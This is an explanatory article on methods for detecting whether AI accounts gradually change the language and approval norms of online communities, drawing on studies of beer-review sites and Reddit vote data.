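# Detecting Gradual AI Influence on the Norms of Online Communities

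## What a community norm is and what it takes to show that an AI changed it

An online community is a group of people who regularly meet on the same site around a shared interest, such as the readers of a subreddit (a topic forum on Reddit), the editors of one area of Wikipedia, or the regulars of a beer-review site. Members develop habits of writing and replying, which newcomers pick up mostly by watching. In many communities, large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now post and reply through their own accounts, rewrite members' drafts, summarise threads and help moderators decide what to remove. This raises the question of how to measure whether these models are slowly changing what the human members do, say and approve of.

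Suppose a home-repair forum gains an AI account that answers questions patiently and usually correctly. A year later the forum is politer and a little blander, and its members disagree less. A moderator credits the account, but the change alone doesn't show that the account altered the forum's norms. The account's own comments are polite, so counting them makes the forum look politer even if no person has changed. Two quarrelsome regulars may have left, or the whole site may have been mellowing for years. Even if members do write more politely, they may only be copying the tone around them, without believing that anybody ought to write that way.

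### Norms, values and discourse

A community norm is a shared expectation about how members behave and should behave. *VALUESCOPE* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2024), a study of Reddit communities, stresses that norms are informal and mostly unwritten. It distinguishes them from values, the deeper ideals that a community aspires to and that guide its members in making and enforcing norms. In the repair forum, helping beginners would be a value, and "don't mock a basic question" would be a norm that serves it. Discourse is what members write: their subjects, wording and tone, and who replies to whom. Researchers can download discourse, but they have to infer norms and values or ask members about them.

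Norms also differ between online communities, and Chandrasekharan et al. (2018) point out that one community may celebrate behaviour that another considers harmful. Whether a rise in politeness is good or bad therefore depends on the forum, and it would be a sign of decline on a site devoted to insult comedy.

Psychologists distinguish descriptive norms, which are what members commonly do, from injunctive norms, which are what members approve or disapprove of. The two are easy to confuse because they often coincide, but they can differ. *Behavioral contagion on social media* gives the example of organ donation, which it describes as widely admired but much less widely practised.

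The split comes from *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990). In one experiment, the researchers watched 139 visitors return to their cars in a hospital garage, where each found a handbill under the windscreen wiper. In a clean garage 11% dropped it on the ground, compared with 41% in a garage the researchers had strewn with litter. When an accomplice first drew attention to the floor by dropping a handbill in plain view, the figures were 6% and 54%. The researchers had changed only the evidence about what people did in that garage. Nobody had argued for littering, and the researchers had no reason to think that visitors approved of it any more than before. An AI account that posts hundreds of courteous replies changes the same kind of evidence, by making courtesy look more common.

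The main result has held up. Cialdini and colleagues also argued that a single piece of litter on clean ground reduces littering, because it makes people notice how clean the place is. But FORRT's *Social Norms*, a teaching text, reports a later replication in which one piece was enough to lead people to litter.

A behaviour can be common without being a norm. Most people brush their teeth in the morning, but they would do so whatever they expected of others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) observes. In the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, people follow a social norm because they believe that enough others in the group follow it and that enough others expect them to follow it too. Without these beliefs, the norm would disappear. Bicchieri's *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (2014) asks the reader to imagine being the last person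 on earth, when the norm of telling the truth would no longer exist, though a broken chair still would.

These beliefs can be wrong, which complicates any measurement. In one study described in the encyclopedia, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. The same could happen on a forum. If most of the comments they see are gentle, members who privately enjoy blunt argument may come to think that everyone else prefers gentleness, and hold back.

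A researcher who finds members of a community behaving alike has to ask why. *Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026) illustrates this with populations of AI agents. Twelve agents played a game for 20 rounds, each deciding how much of ten units to put into a common pot. If contributions converge, the agents may share an expectation, respond to incentives or imitate one another, and the contributions alone do not show which. The researchers therefore asked each agent privately, every round, what contribution it considered typical and what it considered acceptable. The agents' answers converged more tightly on what was typical than on what was acceptable.

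Asking the agents questions also raised their contributions in all four model families, by 0.58 to 1.39 units, because the experimenters fed each agent's answers into its next decision. The size of this effect doesn't carry over to people, but the same problem might. For example, a monthly questionnaire about politeness could itself remind a forum's members to be polite.

For the repair forum, a count of polite comments establishes at most a descriptive norm. Showing an injunctive norm would require asking members what they think others expect, or observing how they respond to rude comments. Bicchieri lists praise, status, ridicule and ostracism among the informal sanctions that keep social norms in place. If members begin to rebuke sharp replies that they used to let pass, then what they approve of has probably changed along with how they behave.

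### Influence without a decisive moment

Most research on AI persuasion studies a single exchange in which a chatbot argues with a person about one claim. The experimenter compares the person's opinion before and after the exchange, can read what the chatbot said, and knows when it was said.

Diffuse influence is a change produced by many small contributions, none of which is decisive or objectionable alone. If the repair forum's account posts 40 replies a day, it will have posted 14,600 by the end of the year. A moderator could read every one and find nothing to remove. No member could name the reply that changed them, and for any particular member there may be no clean "before", because they met the account gradually and in the company of other people's comments. The evidence, if there is any, lies in totals and trends. (Whether an influence of this kind is also manipulation, in the rough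 sense of getting round members' judgement, is a separate matter.)

Small contributions could add up to change a norm because norms depend on what people expect of each other. The encyclopedia describes an honest community into which a large group of thieves moves. The norm of honesty ends when enough residents have stopped expecting honesty from others and so see no reason to be honest themselves, which no single theft would bring about. The same process could just as easily change a norm in a way the residents would like.

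An effect that lasts beyond one encounter is not enough to establish a new norm. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) discusses an experiment in which pairs of people remotely drove robotic vehicles and had to give way to each other. Automatic steering assistance reduced how much they did so, and the reduction persisted after the experimenters switched the assistance off. This is behavioural carryover between people, but a stable norm would also need shared expectations and reinforcement across many encounters. Yasseri and colleagues conclude that only long-term studies could link such carryover to stable norms.

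### Three ways an average can move

Most measures of a community are averages, such as mean politeness, mean comment length, or the share of comments that contain an insult. When an AI joins, the average can move in three ways. A composition effect comes from counting the AI's text, with no change in any person. A turnover effect comes from some people leaving and others joining. A member change occurs when people who stay change their behaviour or attitudes.

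A worked example shows how much this matters. Let a program rate each comment for toxicity from 0 (harmless) to 1 (abusive), and let the forum's average be 0.20 before the AI arrives. The AI then writes 10% of all comments, at an average of 0.05. If people go on exactly as before, the new average is

0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.185.

The forum looks 7.5% less toxic and nobody has changed. Now suppose that people's own average also falls, from 0.20 to 0.19. The forum's average becomes

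0.9 × 0.19 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.176.

Of the total drop of 0.024, 0.015 is the composition effect and only 0.009 comes from people. A moderator who credited the whole drop to better manners would overstate the human part by a factor of more than 2.5.

Even the 0.009 may not come from anyone changing how they write. Suppose that before the AI came, a few abrasive members wrote one tenth of the human comments and averaged 0.29, while everyone else averaged 0.19. The overall human average was then 0.20. If the abrasive members leave, it falls to 0.19, even if everyone who remains writes as they did before.

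Turnover on this scale is common. In *Averaging Gone Wrong*, Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues (2016) analysed more than a billion Reddit comments and found that the average comment became 14% shorter between 2008 and 2014. Yet when they grouped users by the year of their first post, every group wrote longer comments over time. Users who joined in 2008 were writing comments 16% longer by 2014. The overall average fell because many later arrivals joined and wrote shorter comments from the start, so the fall was not evidence that members were putting in less effort. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

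Grouping people by year of arrival does not fully solve the problem, because people also leave. Barbosa and colleagues found that the average number of posts per user rose over time within each yearly group because the less active users dropped out, while those who stayed had posted often from the beginning. Comment length, however, grew within each group regardless of how long users stayed. Only a comparison of the same people at two dates can show whether people changed their behavior or the group's average shifted because some of them left.

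Real changes often combine shifts among existing users with the arrival of new ones. Waller and Anderson, in *Quantifying social media's social structure*, measured political polarisation on Reddit by where activity took place. The share of political activity in far-left and far-right communities rose from 2.8% in January 2015 to 24.8% in November 2016. Existing users shifted during 2016, all at about the same time. But users new to politics on the site, who accounted for 38% of the activity, made the rise 2.17 times as large as it would otherwise have been. By this measure, they contributed a little over half of the rise.

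The three-way split divides a change into parts without identifying what caused them. If members leave because the AI has made the forum dull, the turnover is itself an effect of the AI. If members grow politer because polite AI comments fill the page, a composition effect has led to a member change. The parts are also hard to separate in practice when members paste in chatbot text under their own names. A researcher can set aside comments from accounts that announce they are automated, but finding pasted text requires AI-text detectors, which miss some AI text and flag some human writing.

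### Estimating what would have happened anyway

Suppose a researcher follows the same 500 members for a year, excludes all AI text, and finds that their average toxicity fell from 0.20 to 0.19. Toxicity might have fallen without the AI. To isolate the AI's effect, the researcher would need to compare this result with the counterfactual, the same forum over the same year without the AI participant. Nobody can observe that, so every study design in this field uses a substitute for it, and each relies on an assumption that cannot be fully checked against the data.

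Difference-in-differences compares the change in the forum with the change in a similar community that had no AI. If members' toxicity there fell from 0.20 to 0.194, then 0.006 of the repair forum's fall would probably have happened anyway, and the AI's estimated effect is the remaining 0.004. The two forums can start at different levels, but the method assumes that toxicity would have changed by the same amount in both without the AI. It fails if the comparison forum is also exposed to the AI's influence, for instance because the same people write in both.

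An interrupted time series needs only one community. The researcher fits the trend over the months before a known date and tests whether the measure departs from it afterwards. This assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else important, such as a rule change or an election, happened around that date. The method suits an AI that arrives all at once. If an account instead builds up from three replies a week to fifty a day, the measure may change so gradually that the change looks like part of the old trend.

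With synthetic control, the researcher compares the exposed community with a weighted average of several unexposed ones. The researcher chooses the weights (say, 50%, 30% and 20%) so that the average closely tracks the exposed community for a long period before the AI arrived. The gap between the two after that is the estimate of the AI's effect. This assumes that the average would have kept tracking the exposed community without the AI, and that AI has not affected any of the comparison communities. Unaffected communities become harder to find as AI text spreads.

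A randomised trial decides by chance who is exposed to the AI, which makes the groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody thought to measure. This design therefore needs the weakest assumptions about the past, but it does require that treating one group doesn't affect the other. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, a 2026 social media study, checked for such indirect effects among participants and detected none. According to the paper, this is probably because participants rarely shared one another's posts and the accounts they did repost changed quickly, with an average renewal rate of 0.78 a month.

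In a forum where the same few hundred regulars read the same threads, if half of them see the AI's replies and grow politer, the other half will read their politer comments too. The measured difference between the two groups will then understate the AI's effect. Randomising whole communities instead of individual users addresses this problem, but it requires many communities.

### How large is a change?

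Studies use different scales, so researchers often report an effect size in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. Researchers divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, and the result, usually written *d*, does not depend on the scale's units. By a common rule of thumb, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

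*Tailored to you* (2026), a study of people using personalised language models over time, found that participants as a whole approved more of seeking advice from chatbots after the study than before. Approval was lower, however, in the two personalised conditions than in the control group (*d* = −0.23 and −0.16). If scores follow a bell curve, −0.23 puts the average participant in that condition at about the 41st percentile of the control group. Personalisation therefore lowered approval relative to the control group, although a before-and-after comparison alone would have suggested that it raised approval. Approval of sharing intimate information with an AI rose much more over the study, and the personalised groups did not differ significantly from the controls.

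Diffuse influence will often be smaller than this. If the toxicity of single comments in the repair forum has a standard deviation of 0.20, the members' fall of 0.01 is a *d* of 0.05. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 6,300 independent comments on each side, and more in practice, since comments by the same person resemble one another. The effect size also depends on whether the researcher uses the standard deviation of single comments or of monthly averages, which vary far less. If the monthly averages have a standard deviation of 0.005, the same fall of 0.01 is a *d* of 2.

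## Beer-review sites: measuring how a community's language drifts

The beer-review sites BeerAdvocate and RateBeer are a good place to start measuring how much a community's writing changes without AI, because researchers have studied their reviews from years when no chatbot could have written them. In *No country for old members*, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, West and colleagues (2013) tracked how each site's shared language changed and how well individual members kept up with it.

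Both sites had run for more than ten years, and the researchers could download every review along with its author. SNAP's *Web data*, a catalogue from a Stanford research group, lists 1,586,259 BeerAdvocate reviews by 33,387 users up to November 2011. It also lists 2,924,127 RateBeer reviews by 40,213 users. Only about one user in eight wrote more than 50 reviews, which limits the study of how members change because it requires a long record from each person.

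The reviewers had their own vocabulary. *The speaker shapes the language and the language shapes the speaker*, a blog post about the study, gives the example of a beer's smell, which members of one site called either "aroma" or "S". A researcher can track which term was more common at any date and which members used it.

### Scoring a review against its month

A community's language is more than a few telling words, however. (Following single words that AI systems favour is a separate method.) Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues built a snapshot language model for each month, a statistical summary of that month's reviews that gives the probability of each word following the one before it. A review's cross-entropy is how surprising its word pairs are, on average, under such a model:

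H = −(1/N) × [log₂ P(pair 1) + log₂ P(pair 2) + … + log₂ P(pair N)]

N is the number of word pairs in the review, and P is the probability of the second word of a pair given the first. The result is in bits, and halving a probability adds one bit of surprise.

Suppose a short review has four word pairs, whose probabilities under the current month's model are 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 and 1/16. The pairs carry 2, 3, 3 and 4 bits of surprise, so the review scores 12/4 = 3 bits, which means each word is on average about as hard to predict as a fair draw from eight options. If these phrases go out of fashion over the next few years and each probability halves, the same review scores (3 + 4 + 4 + 5)/4 = 4 bits under the later model.

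A member's score can therefore rise because the member's language changed or because the community's did. Scoring reviews against models from other months helps separate these causes. Suppose a member's 2005 reviews scored 3 bits under the 2005 model. If their 2008 reviews score 4 bits under the 2008 model but still 3 under the 2005 one, the member has probably kept writing in the style of 2005.

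By the same arithmetic, AI text could distort the measure. If AI accounts came to write half of a site's text and never used those four phrases, each probability would roughly halve. The member would then seem to have drifted one bit away from the community, even if every other person wrote exactly as before. If the AI accounts wrote a tenth of the text, the shift would be about 0.15 bits. Avoiding this composition effect means building the snapshot models from people's text alone, as far as anyone can identify it.

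### Members settle while the community moves on

On both sites, members at first learned the community's language and readily took up new expressions. Then their own language stopped changing while the community's continued to change, so they fell steadily further behind. According to the blog post, members were typically most open to new expressions about a third of the way through their time on the site, whether they stayed for one year or ten. Nobody can locate that point until the member has left, but Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues found that a member's early language helped to predict how long they would stay.

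If an AI account is changing how people write, newcomers are therefore the likeliest to show it first. An average over all members could hide the change for a long time, because the veterans in it have mostly stopped adapting to anyone. A monitor should follow people who joined at about the same time as separate groups. (Even then, taking up the local wording doesn't show that a member approves of anything.)

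The beer study does not show that newcomers, despite their openness, cause a community's language to drift, as Koshy, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modeling Group Socialization in Online Communities*. They tested influence in both directions on 112 subreddits, treating each user's words as a mixture of the subreddit's own language and the language of other subreddits where the user had posted the month before. This mixture predicted unseen comments modestly better than a model in which everyone fully adopts the local language. Both did much better than a model in which users only bring in language from elsewhere. Influence therefore seems to run both ways, but mostly from the community to the newcomer.

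That is mildly reassuring about a few AI accounts joining an established forum. Koshy and colleagues also cite earlier work that found no significant change in the language of subreddits that received a massive surge of users after Reddit added them to its default feed. But those newcomers were people, most of whom presumably posted a little and had to learn the local norms, while an AI account can post more than any regular, every day, for years.

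The lifecycle might help identify such accounts, but this is an inference from how people behaved on two websites, and the beer study did not test it. A language model that reads each thread before replying could keep matching the community's current phrasing indefinitely, and might stand out because it never settles as the beer reviewers did. An AI account with a fixed style might instead look like a settled veteran from its first post.

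There is also evidence that many people do not age in this way. In *All Who Wander*, Tan and Lee (2015) studied 157,000 Reddit users who had each made at least 50 posts, and compared every post with the language of its subreddit that month. When they looked only at grammar or very common words, they found that users did not drift steadily away from the subreddit's language. When they included frequent content words, they found that users kept moving closer to it. These users also tried about 2.5 new subreddits in every ten posts, so they were often newcomers somewhere, which may be why they did not drift away.

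Ageing may therefore be a feature of long membership in one community. A test for accounts that never age would have to compare members with similar histories in the same community, and it could still wrongly flag many people. If the language of 5% of 1,000 long-standing human members never settled, the test would flag 50 people alongside, say, ten AI accounts.

### How much communities change without AI

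Other online communities drift too. In *To Act or React?*, Habib, Bin Musa and colleagues (2019) compared the topics of 3,000 of Reddit's most active subreddits from month to month between January 2015 and October 2018, along with smaller sets of hateful, banned and related ones. They arranged the monthly records in a tree, with similar months on nearby branches, and measured how far up the tree the branches for two months of the same subreddit joined. A stable community would score 1 or 2, but the average monthly score for the different categories of subreddit was between 4 and 10. Older communities were generally no more stable than young ones.

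Over their whole lifetimes, however, the ordinary active subreddits had a mean net change in topic of only 8.2 on this scale, which suggests that much of the monthly movement goes back and forth. A moderator can therefore expect June's language to differ from May's. A change well outside the community's usual monthly range, or one that kept going in the same direction, would be more informative.

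Shuffling the dates is a simple way to check whether a series of measurements has any continuity. In *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents*, Kopteva (2026) did this for Moltbook, a platform where AI agents post and reply to one another. Word counts from consecutive observations, typically about six hours apart, were more alike than counts paired after shuffling. If shuffling had made no difference, the apparent drift from one observation to the next could have been noise.

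News produces some of the largest jumps. *Are Proactive Interventions for Reddit Communities Feasible?* (Habib, Bin Musa and colleagues, 2021) reports that the vocabulary of r/feminism changed sharply between October and November 2016, mostly because Hillary Clinton lost the US presidential election. Wildfires brought unfamiliar users to r/Australia in January 2020, and r/newzealand had a similar influx after the Christchurch mosque shootings.

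To allow for such events, the researchers measured each subreddit's position relative to others. For each month, they ranked the other subreddits by how similar their vocabulary was to that subreddit's, then compared the ranking with the next month's, giving most weight to the top of the list. Between November 2019 and April 2020, discussion on r/news moved from American primary elections to COVID-19. But subreddits that had resembled r/news, such as r/usnews, still did, so its relative position changed much less than its vocabulary.

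This correction can hide AI influence. If AI text spreads through a whole group of similar forums at the same time, they may all change together and keep the same neighbours. A relative measure would then show little change, so anyone monitoring the forums would also need to measure the absolute change.

News can also change how people behave towards each other. When Jeffrey Epstein died in August 2019, the subreddit r/conspiracy appeared on Reddit's homepage and drew a large outside audience. In *Effects of Mainstream Visibility on Conspiracy Communities*, Attanasio, Corso and colleagues (2026) found that the toxicity of the subreddit's established users fell at once by 1.14 standard deviations of the daily series and did not clearly rebound in the following months. They could not tell whether the cause was self-restraint in front of an audience, stricter moderation or the milder tone of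 the newcomers. If a moderator had introduced a polite AI account that week, the account would have appeared to cause the drop.

### Rare words, long posts and unequal samples

Some apparent drift comes from the measure itself. A word that occurs once in a month of 10,000 words has a probability of 1/10,000 and carries 13.3 bits of surprise. In a month of a million words, a single occurrence carries 19.9 bits. People who post in busy communities can therefore seem further from the local language just because those communities produce more text.

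For this reason Tan and Lee, who scored single words instead of word pairs, kept only the most frequent words from a vocabulary of 180,000, for example the top 100 or 1,000. They replaced all the others with a single placeholder. They also warn that sampling fewer of a community's posts would not by itself solve the problem, because rare words cause it.

They included each post in the text from which they estimated the community's language, so a post partly predicted itself. This matters more for AI accounts, though hardly at all in a large subreddit. If an AI account writes a fifth of a small forum's text, its posts will look typical because they make up a fifth of the text used to estimate what is typical. Leaving an account's own posts out of that estimate before scoring it removes this advantage.

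Differences in post length also make scores harder to compare. The median review has 126 words on BeerAdvocate and 54 on RateBeer. Cross-entropy is an average, so length alone doesn't raise the score, but one odd phrase affects a short review more than a long one. A single word pair with 10 extra bits of surprise raises the score of a 54-word review by 0.19 bits and that of a 126-word review by only 0.08. Long posts may also go beyond the stock phrases that open most reviews. Scoring the same number of words from every post makes the comparison fairer, particularly if an AI writes longer posts than people do.

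Rarefaction cuts samples of unequal size down to the same size. The researcher picks a number of words that even the smallest sample can supply, draws that many at random from each sample, calculates the measure, and repeats this many times to get a stable average. Kopteva applied rarefaction to entropy, which measures how evenly a text uses the words in its vocabulary. Larger samples contain more distinct words, so they tend to have higher entropy even if nobody writes differently. On Moltbook in May 2026, the correlation between raw entropy and the number of posts collected was 0.94.

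Kopteva took 50 draws of 703 words from each observation, using the counts of its 200 most common words. Average entropy in these rarefied samples fell from 6.297 bits in April to 6.137 in May, so the agents were using their common words less evenly. Six of the May observations contained 300 posts or fewer, compared with the usual 750. With those six left out, raw entropy rose by 0.050 bits instead of falling by 0.035, while the fall in rarefied entropy grew from 0.160 bits to 0.172.

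Rarefaction did not remove the problem entirely, since the May figures still had a correlation of 0.33 with the number of posts when the draws were 5,000 words. Someone monitoring a forum could likewise build each month's snapshot model from random samples of equal size, but should also restrict the vocabulary and check that the result holds at a different sample size.

Equal samples also help with baselines. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026), a study of AI-agent communities, measured whether posts within each community became more alike from week to week, using at most 1,000 randomly chosen posts. It compared each community's trend with that of a random sample from all 42 communities, matched in size to the average community.

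### Distance in meaning

Cross-entropy depends on wording, so two reviews that make the same point in different words can score very differently. Researchers can compare meanings using embedding distance. A program turns each post into a list of hundreds of numbers, called an embedding, so that posts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The researcher averages the embeddings of a community's posts in one period and measures the angle between that average and a new post's embedding. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of this angle, so it is 0 for identical directions and 1 for a right angle. For example, the two-number embeddings (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.6, so their distance is 0.4. Embedding drift is the movement of the community's average from one period to the next.

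To study how newcomers fitted in on r/conspiracy, Attanasio and colleagues represented each post as 384 numbers. Each week they averaged the posts of established users, those who had posted before Epstein's arrest in July 2019, and measured how far newcomers' posts were from that average. The average excluded newcomers' posts, so an influx of newcomers could not directly shift it.

People who joined between the arrest and the death, and whose first post was in a thread about Epstein, stayed closest to the established users. Those who joined in the month after the death stayed further away. The differences were modest, with weekly averages for all groups between about 0.66 and 0.74.

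The researchers then repeated the comparison with cross-entropy, using weekly models of word pairs. The two methods gave consistent results for three of the four groups of newcomers. The exception was the largest group, the 103,591 users who joined before the death but first posted on another subject. Attanasio and colleagues treat that group's results with caution. The methods can differ without either being wrong, since people can take up a community's subjects without its phrasing, or the reverse. If members began running their drafts through a chatbot, for instance, their wording might change a lot while their meaning, and therefore their embedding distance, barely changed.

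Neither method could show whether the closest newcomers had adapted to r/conspiracy or had already written that way before they joined. To find out, a researcher needs a record of how the same people wrote elsewhere before joining, the kind that Koshy and colleagues included in their model.

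## Thirteen Reddit communities: measuring what members approve of

Language drift alone can't show what a forum's members approve of, because they can pick up a tone they don't much like or keep writing in an old style after their tastes have changed. Votes are the most plentiful record of approval on Reddit. Readers vote comments up or down, and a comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. In *VALUESCOPE*, Park and colleagues used these scores to estimate how much members of 13 subreddits approve of different degrees of politeness, humour and formality.

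### Approval as a curve

The method adapts the return potential model from social psychology. In *A Conceptual and Measurement Model for Norms and Roles*, Jackson (1963) described a norm as a curve showing how much a group would approve of each degree of a behaviour in a given situation. Staff at four state mental hospitals read short scenarios, such as a patient asking a psychiatrist for three days' leave with his wife. They rated six possible responses, each more authoritative than the last, on a nine-point scale from "approve highly" to "disapprove highly". The average rating of each response gives one point on the curve.

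Jackson left out what staff predicted a colleague would do, because people can predict an act without caring whether it happens. The curve therefore represents an injunctive norm. Here are some invented ratings for replies to a beginner's question on a home-repair forum, from −4 to +4:

| Reply | Average approval in January | Average approval in December |
|---|---|---|
| Very blunt | −1.0 | −2.0 |
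| Blunt | +2.0 | +0.5 |
| Neutral | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Polite | +1.0 | +2.5 |
| Very polite | −0.5 | +1.0 |

The peak, which Jackson calls the point of maximum return, has moved from "blunt" to "polite". This could happen while the average reply stays just as blunt, because regulars write from habit. The change would then show in the curve but not in a count of polite comments.

The curve's intensity is its average distance from zero in either direction. Here it rises from 1.2 to 1.5, so members have come to care more about tone. Crystallization is how closely members agree in their ratings. Jackson considered a norm well established when intensity and crystallization were both high, but in some hospitals staff felt most strongly about the matters they agreed on least.

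### From "ty!" to "thank you"

Park and colleagues used language models to write alternative comments and predict their votes, rather than asking Reddit users to rate them. The original comments dated from 2019 to 2023 and came from subreddits on gender, politics, science and finance. The researchers measured politeness, supportiveness, sarcasm, humour, formality and verbosity.

1. **Score the comment.** GPT-4 compared 1,250 pairs of comments for each topic and dimension, choosing, for example, the more formal of the two. The researchers trained a small model on these choices and used it to compare each comment with at least 30 others. The comment's score is the share of comparisons it wins. In the paper's example, "ty!" has a formality of 0.2. (For verbosity they simply counted characters.)
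2. **Rewrite it.** Another language model, Llama 3, rewrote the comment to five different degrees of formality, with instructions to keep the meaning. "Ty!" became "thank you", which scores 0.4. Automatic filters discarded about a third of all rewrites, mostly to remove text that was not fluent or had strayed from the original.
3. **Predict the votes.** For each subreddit, the researchers trained a model on real comments and their scores, along with the post's title and the time of the comment. With title and time held fixed, the example gives "ty!" a predicted preference score of 2 and "thank you" a score of 5. A rise of 0.2 in formality therefore goes with a rise of 3 in approval.
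4. **Draw the curve.** They repeated this for 50,000 original comments per subreddit and plotted the average change in approval against the change in formality.

The horizontal axis of this curve shows the change from the original comment, which complicates using the curve for monitoring. Suppose members like a politeness of 0.7 best. If their comments average 0.5, the peak is at +0.2. If the comments later average 0.6, the peak moves to +0.1, although nobody's preference has changed. To track a norm, a researcher would need to rewrite the same set of comments each period, score them against a fixed comparison set, and retrain the vote predictor on that period's votes.

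### How accurate are the steps?

Three graduate students who knew the subreddits judged 450 pairs of comments on every dimension except verbosity. Their agreement averaged 0.56 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It ranged from 0.40 to 0.77 across topics and dimensions, so even people often disagree about which of two comments is more sarcastic or more formal. The small scoring models matched the students' majority view on anywhere from 67% of pairs, for sarcasm in finance, to 93%, for humour in science, compared with 50% for guessing.

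Annotators checked 195 rewrites and found that 86% kept at least roughly the original meaning. They thought 71% could plausibly appear in the subreddit, compared with 91% of the original comments. The rewrites were least convincing in politics, where annotators took only 13% for human writing and said that a "politically correct" tone revealed the rest as machine-written.

The rewrites are also meant to vary only one dimension, but "thank you" is three times as long as "ty!", so some of the predicted gain could come from length.

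The vote predictor picked the higher-scoring of two comments 73.9% of the time. It was right only about 62% of the time when given the comment text alone, so roughly half of its advantage over guessing came from the title and the time. Those are identical for a comment and its rewrite, so the estimated effect of formality depends mostly on the text, from which the model predicts less accurately. Averaging over thousands of comments reduces random errors but can't remove a consistent bias.

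### Elections, a breakaway forum and later change

Park and colleagues estimated average approval for each half-year. In r/republican and r/democrats, approval of humour and supportiveness rose steeply around the 2020 US presidential election, then declined until 2023. In r/libertarian the election made less difference, and approval of supportiveness rose over the whole period. If an AI account had arrived in the autumn of 2020, an observer could easily have mistaken it for the cause of these changes. News shocks that change a forum's vocabulary create the same problem.

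In 2021, members who disliked the culture of the finance subreddit r/wallstreetbets founded r/wallstreetbetsnew. Approval in the new subreddit moved towards supportiveness and away from humour, while approval in the original moved the other way. The researchers suggest that the departures may have changed the original's culture. That would be a turnover effect, in which a community's approval shifts because members who prefer supportiveness leave, even if no one changes their mind.

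They also tested whether approval in 2019–2020 predicted how much it would change by 2021–2023. Approval in the earlier period explained 4% to 27% of the variation in change, depending on the dimension. Adding a measure of crystallization, or how much members agree, raised the range to 9% to 28%. Approval changed more where it was strong but members agreed less, which is consistent with Jackson's theory.

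This is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers defined change as earlier approval minus later approval, so earlier approval is part of the outcome it is supposed to predict. If the two periods were unrelated but equally variable, earlier approval would still "explain" 50% of the variance in the difference, since an unusually high first measurement tends to be followed by a lower one. Their crystallization measure captures how much predicted scores vary between comments, whereas Jackson measured disagreement between people. A comment's score doesn't show that disagreement, since +10 could come from 10 upvotes or from 110 upvotes and 100 downvotes.

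A vote predictor can go out of date quickly. *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025), a successor to ValueScope by some of the same researchers, tested a ValueScope-style predictor on 45 subreddits. Trained on comments from 2022, the predictor was right on 83.7% of pairs from the same period but only 68.0% of pairs from January 2023. The researchers' own model, which weighs 19 attributes such as empathy and directness, fell from 84.9% to 69.3%. Some of the loss may reflect new subjects rather than new tastes, so a drop in accuracy alone does not show that a norm has changed.

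What members approve of also changes without chatbots. *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* (2024) looked for qualities that highly upvoted comments shared in at least 60 of 80 subreddits. In 2016 these were humour, relatability and concision, but by 2022 concision was no longer among them. ChatGPT was released only at the end of 2022, so it is unlikely to have caused the change.

### Whose approval does a vote record?

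Votes are useful because people cast them in the ordinary course of reading, without a researcher asking. But Reddit publishes a comment's score without identifying the voters, so a researcher can exclude comments by suspected bots but cannot subtract the bots' votes. Suppose polite replies in the repair forum usually score 4 and blunt ones 5. Two automated upvotes on every polite reply would move the peak to "polite" even if no member voted differently. Excluding AI-written comments would not remove this composition effect in approval.

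Vote counts leave out members who read without voting, and they can include votes from passing outsiders. They also depend on how many people see a comment, how early it appears and whether others have already voted for it. Li and colleagues warn that upvotes may show local popularity more than what a community considers desirable. Votes don't show what voters think other members expect, and in Bicchieri's account that belief is part of what makes something a social norm.

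Moderators affect the curve too, by removing comments before many people can vote on them. The subreddit r/askscience forbids jokes, yet an appendix to the ValueScope paper reports that it has a stronger preference for humorous comments than r/shittyaskscience, a parody of it. The main text reports the opposite, that r/askscience prefers serious comments, so the result is uncertain. The researchers suggest in the appendix that a funny comment that also follows the rules is usually a good one. If moderators delete the bad jokes, the predictor learns mainly from the good ones. An AI moderation tool that removed more jokes could likewise make a community appear to like humour more.

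Votes partly reward good writing. *The Language of Approval* (Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan, 2025) analysed 11 million posts in 100 subreddits, adjusting for the author's reputation and the time of posting. An increase of one standard deviation in readability raised the odds of a high score by about 40%, while toxicity lowered them by only about 5%. An AI account that writes clearly could therefore collect many upvotes without any change in the community's norms. The researchers also cite evidence that people who receive many upvotes go on to post better-received content, which is one way a change in approval could later change behaviour.

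### Language models as raters

ValueScope takes its approval data from real votes instead of simply asking a language model what a community likes. Models can be poor judges of this. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gave models comments from 15 subreddits and asked whether each was among the community's most upvoted. With basic prompts, the models missed more than 80% of the comments the community had valued. GPT-4o often rejected short jokes and casual swearing as low-effort or unprofessional, and overrated comments that sounded authoritative but were wrong.

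Better prompts helped, but the best prompted model scored only 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. A much smaller model trained on each community's own votes scored 0.74. Ranking the least toxic comments as the most valued scored 0.45, which is worse than guessing. The prompted models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, and newer ones may do better.

AI models' stylistic preferences could affect ValueScope's results through GPT-4's judgements of what counts as polite or formal, and through Llama's rewrites. The rewrites are the bigger worry for detecting AI influence. If a community comes to like chatbot-style prose, predicted approval will rise for every rewrite that sounds like a chatbot. This would look like a new taste for formality or politeness, depending on which one the researcher had asked Llama to vary.

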